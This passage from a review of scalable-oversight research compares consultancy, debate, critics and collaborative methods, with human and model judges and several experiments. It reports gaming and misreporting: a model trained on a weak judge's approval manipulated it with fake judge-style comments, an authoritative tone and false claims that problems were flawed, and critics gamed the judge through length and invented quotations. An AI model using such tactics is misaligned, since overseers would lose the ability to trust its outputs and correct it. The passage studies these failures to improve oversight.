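Suppose the judge gives the consultant's answer a probability of 0.8 when it is true and 0.6 when it is false, and the consultant's score is that probability. The agent score difference is then 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. A judge forced to say yes or no would accept both answers, since it considers each more likely true than false, and would be right only half the time. But a consultant free to choose its side would still score higher by arguing for the true answer. Under OpenTrust, both scores are 1, so the difference is zero.

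In this example, the agent score difference expresses Roger's condition as a number. With yes-or-no verdicts, it also equals the gap *r* − *w*, which determines how strongly training favours the truth. Roger, Michael and Kenton's team have more in common than their argument suggests, since each of their cases depends on how much more reward a true answer earns than a false one.

Sudhir and colleagues tried the measure on 100 grade-school arithmetic questions. The experts were DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Claude 3.5, and some of the Claude experts had a calculator. GPT-4o mini was the judge. The scores came from the Brier rule, which penalizes the squared distance between a stated probability and the truth, so they are on a different scale from those in the example above.

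| Method | What the judge heard | Agent score difference |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | No arguments | 1.24 |
| One-sided argument | One expert, no questions allowed | 1.23 |
| Consultancy | One expert, who answered questions | 0.28 to 0.37 |
| Debate | Two opposing experts | 1.37 to 1.42 |

Arguing for the right answer was rewarded most in debate and far less in consultancy. But the judge scored 1.24 working alone, so debate added less than 0.2. The low score for consultancy is also hard to interpret, because a single expert who took no questions did the judge almost no harm. Questioning a consultant may give it more chances to persuade, but the consultants also had different instructions from the other experts, which could explain some of the drop.

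The experiment was meant as a demonstration and used one weak judge, easy questions and no training. It reports averages, but Sudhir and colleagues note that the worst case may matter more for very capable systems, since a single piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge could cause a disaster.

### The points that decide the matter

Whether overall accuracy or caught errors matters more depends on how the verdict is used. If someone will act on the answer straight away, overall accuracy matters more, and a judge who trusts a usually reliable model will often do better than one who hears a debate. If the verdict is used as a reward, the gap in reward between true and false answers matters more, and the open results favour debate.

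It is harder to establish whether convincing answers still tend to be true after training, and no experiment with untrained models can settle this. Roger proposed training a consultant to be as convincing as possible and checking whether it learns to defend answers it believes to be false. A stricter test would add a small reward for being wrong, to check that any honesty was more than luck. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) have since trained a lone model to convince a weaker judge, and its reward rose while its accuracy fell. Adding a critic largely prevented this, as long as the critic had a word limit.

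As a baseline, half-wrong consultancy keeps judges from benefiting from blind trust, but it includes falsehoods that the model would never have chosen and that judges find easier to reject. Open consultancy uses the model's real mistakes but lets a judge score well by agreeing. Elasky and colleagues avoid both problems by using open consultancy as their baseline and scoring it with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong answers, so a judge can no longer score well by agreeing with everything.

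## Later tests with human judges and newer models

The judges in Google DeepMind's 2024 experiment were language models that had not been told the consultant was usually right. People often assume this about an AI model they consult, so Recchia and colleagues told human judges that a model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" and measured how well they caught its mistakes.

### People judging a model that is usually right

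In the first study, 192 online participants each answered four two-option questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. They gave a first answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 freely, and then answered again. The experimenters chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four. Before the conversation, half the participants also read the model's argument for each option, which added a one-round debate to open consultancy.

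Participants scored 55% before any help. Those who then questioned the model scored 69%, and those who had also read both arguments scored 73%. The difference between the two groups was not significant in the planned tests. The model alone scored 75%, so people in either group could have matched it by accepting everything it said.

However, when the model was wrong, participants who had read both arguments were right more often (p < 0.001). Unlike the judges in the 2024 debates, they did no worse when the model was right. The evidence is weaker than the p-value suggests, because Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison and each participant saw only one question that the model got wrong.

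Across both groups, participants answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the model was wrong, or 37.5%. Their overall accuracy of 71% implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. The 37.5% overstates how well they caught the model's errors, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had argued for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants got the model to contradict itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. These tactics would probably fail against a model that deceives skilfully or holds a false belief consistently.

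Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the sandwiching experiment by Bowman's team, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On its general-knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that ended in a right answer and 5.6 in those that ended in a wrong one. People may have given their own answer when they knew it and trusted the model when they didn't, but the difference could also arise because harder questions led to longer conversations. If trust explains much of the gain from working with a model, that gain will shrink as models come to know everything their users know.

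In the second study, 106 freelancers had more time and access to the web. Each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they read an answer with an argument by GPT-4, then did about 20 minutes of online research. The answers were again right 75% of the time. Half of the freelancers also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate, but the lists did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

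After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even among those who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. Someone who confirms one detail of an argument may come to trust its conclusion too. But web searches may also mislead beginners on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. A fair comparison would need people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answers. Only ten people did so, and their scores averaged 73% but ranged from 50% to 90%. The group was too small and its scores too varied to settle the matter.

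Both models dated from 2023, and neither study included a multi-round debate. In the published version, Recchia and colleagues write that little can be concluded from their results about scalable oversight in general. They knew of no public test in which any method had beaten open consultancy with human judges and a modern model as the consultant.

The consultants in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* defended assigned answers, so the paper does not test open consultancy. It does show that people can benefit from hearing a newer model argue both sides. Copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technical developments. Human accuracy rose from 41% before a debate to 58% after it (p = 0.028), but went from 51% to 49% in consultancy. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a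 drop that could be due to chance.

### A critic that is free to agree

Elasky and colleagues ran the most direct test of the 2024 pattern on newer models. A strong model, the proposer, writes its own solution to a problem. In both open consultancy and debate, it defends that solution to a weaker judge. Debate adds a second copy of the strong model as a critic, which may agree or disagree with the solution. The judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the solution is correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples.

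They scored the judges with macro-F1. A judge's F1 on wrong solutions is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong solutions it rejected and the share of its rejections that were correct, so it is low if either share is low. Macro-F1 is the average of this score and the equivalent score for right solutions. If a proposer is right 84% of the time, a judge who accepts everything has an accuracy of 84% but a macro-F1 of only 0.46, because its F1 on wrong solutions is zero.

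Debate raised macro-F1 in three of the five proposer-judge pairings. The table shows each change from consultancy to debate, and "checked" means the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Proposer / judge | Task | Macro-F1 gain | Wrong solutions accepted | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 points | 70% → 47% | 100% → 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 49% → 22% | 88% → 91% |
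| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 61% → 33% | 99% → 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 42% → 42% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 38% → 43% | 67% → 53% |

The acceptance rates were calculated from the published error counts and are approximate, because the two methods did not always cover exactly the same solutions. Elasky and colleagues report the improvement as a share of all verdicts, and by that measure mistaken acceptances fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points in the top three pairings. Most solutions were right, so this measure understates the change among wrong solutions, where the acceptance rate fell by 23 to 28 points.

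Judges in these three pairings accepted at least 95% of correct solutions under both methods, so debate also improved overall accuracy, which it had often lowered in 2024. This is probably because the critic could agree, whereas the second debater in 2024 always had to oppose the protagonist.

The logic puzzles also help separate the effect of persuasion from the effect of question difficulty, which the 2024 experiment could not do. Elasky and colleagues had the same judges assess solutions with and without the proposer's defence. Without a defence, Opus 4.5 accepted about 65% of right solutions and 41% of wrong ones. With a defence, it accepted 96% of right solutions and 70% of wrong ones. The problems were equally hard both times, so the defence itself made the judge more willing to accept wrong solutions. It also helped the judge recognize right ones, and the judge made fewer errors overall.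 On the programming tasks, a defence made little consistent difference.

### When a critic helps

According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps under two conditions. The critic must be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is from the solution alone, and the judge must check what the critic says, not just summarize it. Being better at checking solutions than at writing them is not enough, since that was true of the strong model in all five pairings.

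*When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, describes a case in which both conditions held. A program had to build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes added up to *s*, or report that this was impossible. It treated any *s* of at least *n* as large enough, although the smallest possible sum is 2*n* − 1. Without a critic, the judge reran the sample inputs, found no fault and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the true minimum, the judge tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3, saw that the sum could not be less than 5, and rejected the program.

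In another case, a program printed 4 instead of 1 for the input 0, and the critic named that input. The judge, gpt-oss-20B, drew up a table of checks in which it credited the program with a nonexistent special rule for 0, and accepted the program with 99% confidence. This judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts when there was no critic, but in only 16% to 31% when there was one. The critic's presence seems to have made the judge less likely to check for itself.

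Those rates come from a single AI reviewer, Claude Opus, which labelled 51 to 89 transcripts per figure on the programming tasks. No person checked the labels, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large drop. A bigger problem is that both conditions failed together in the two pairings where debate did not help, so the experiment cannot show whether either condition would be enough alone. Five pairings are also too few to separate the effects of the conditions from those of general ability.

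Results with a different judge support the first condition. When Qwen3.5-122B replaced the 35B model as judge of the programming debates, the advantage of debate shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the stronger judge did much better in consultancy while debate scores barely changed. Giving the original judge simpler instructions also roughly halved the advantage, to 7.3 points. The original instructions had produced part of the advantage by urging the judge to be sceptical, which made it worse in consultancy.

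In the three successful pairings, the judge's macro-F1 ended up within 3 points of the critic's. The judge had, in effect, acquired the critic's ability to tell good solutions from bad. This is useful when the critic is honest, as these critics presumably were, but the results are weaker evidence about how a judge would perform with a deceptive critic.

Giving the judge more to read does not explain the gain. Elasky and colleagues ran a control in which two consultants independently wrote and defended their own solutions to the programming tasks. Using two consultants instead of one made no significant difference for the stronger Qwen judge and lowered the weaker one's macro-F1 by 5.6 points. Rebuttals do not explain the gain either. In the successful pairings, a judge who saw only the solution and the critic's first message reached the same verdict as after a full debate in 94% to 99% of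 cases. In the 2024 experiment, one round had also worked about as well as three.

### Experts who may change their minds

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, had two strong models work together instead of competing. The models start with different answers, look for the source of their disagreement, and may adopt each other's answer. They have up to five turns before a weaker judge decides. The test used 620 expert-level questions on which the two models had disagreed and one of them was right.

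Judges averaged 62.1% accuracy with this method, 49.2% with debate, and 57.0% when they read two independent arguments. In a comparison of judges of different ability, the weakest scored 6.3 points higher with this method than with debate, while the stronger ones scored about 3 points lower. Jiang and colleagues conclude that weak judges find it easier to confirm an agreement than to settle a dispute.

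The experts agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then adopted their answer more than 99% of the time, whether or not it was right. Always trusting the better expert in each pair would have scored 64.6%. The method relies on the experts rather than the judge to find the truth, and Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are honest. It may be a good way to get answers from trustworthy models, but it offers little protection against judges accepting wrong answers, as they did in open consultancy.

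### What happens when the verdict becomes a reward

None of these experiments trained a model on the judge's verdicts. No published experiment appears to have trained a consultant exactly as Roger proposed, but a 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes closest. In its baseline, which is similar to open consultancy, a model solves a mathematics problem, and a weaker judge reads the solution and decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times, and the model's reward is the share of favourable votes. The experimenters knew the right answers but used them only to measure progress.

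The model was a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which could solve about 67% of the problems itself. Training on this weak judge's approval first raised the model's accuracy from slightly below that level to a peak of 72.6%. Accuracy then fell while the reward kept rising.

The model had learned to manipulate the judge. By 30% of the way through training, it was adding comments written to look like the judge's own remarks to about 90% of its solutions. It also adopted an authoritative tone and sometimes declared the problem itself flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 over the same period. The 2024 experiments on misleading people through RLHF had found a similar gap between the answers human judges approved and the correct ones.

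Roger's condition that the right answer must be easier to defend seems to have held well enough early in training for the model to improve. Kenton and colleagues instructed a model to give wrong answers, and training overrode the instruction, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win approval. Later, the model learned to make wrong answers convincing. The condition can therefore stop holding during training, and a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop training.

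Adding a critic, trained alongside the model and rewarded whenever the judge rejected a solution, raised peak accuracy to 74.7%. This closed about 45% of the remaining gap to the 77.3% reached by training directly on the right answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training went on. In preliminary trials, critics not trained alongside the model did no better than no critic. A helpful critique of a fixed solution, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, may therefore not be enough once the model is learning to fool the judge.

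The critic learned to manipulate the judge too. Without a word limit, it wrote at great length and won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues restored the balance with limits of up to 150 words, but these left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. Instructing the critic to confirm correct solutions had no lasting effect because it received more reward for objecting.

Rebuttals also mattered more here than in the tests without training. When Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its responses to fewer than fifty words, the critic began inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge often believed them. Letting the first model reply made the judge more reliable and brought accuracy nearly back to the level reached with the stronger judge, although the replies relied on capital letters and accusations.
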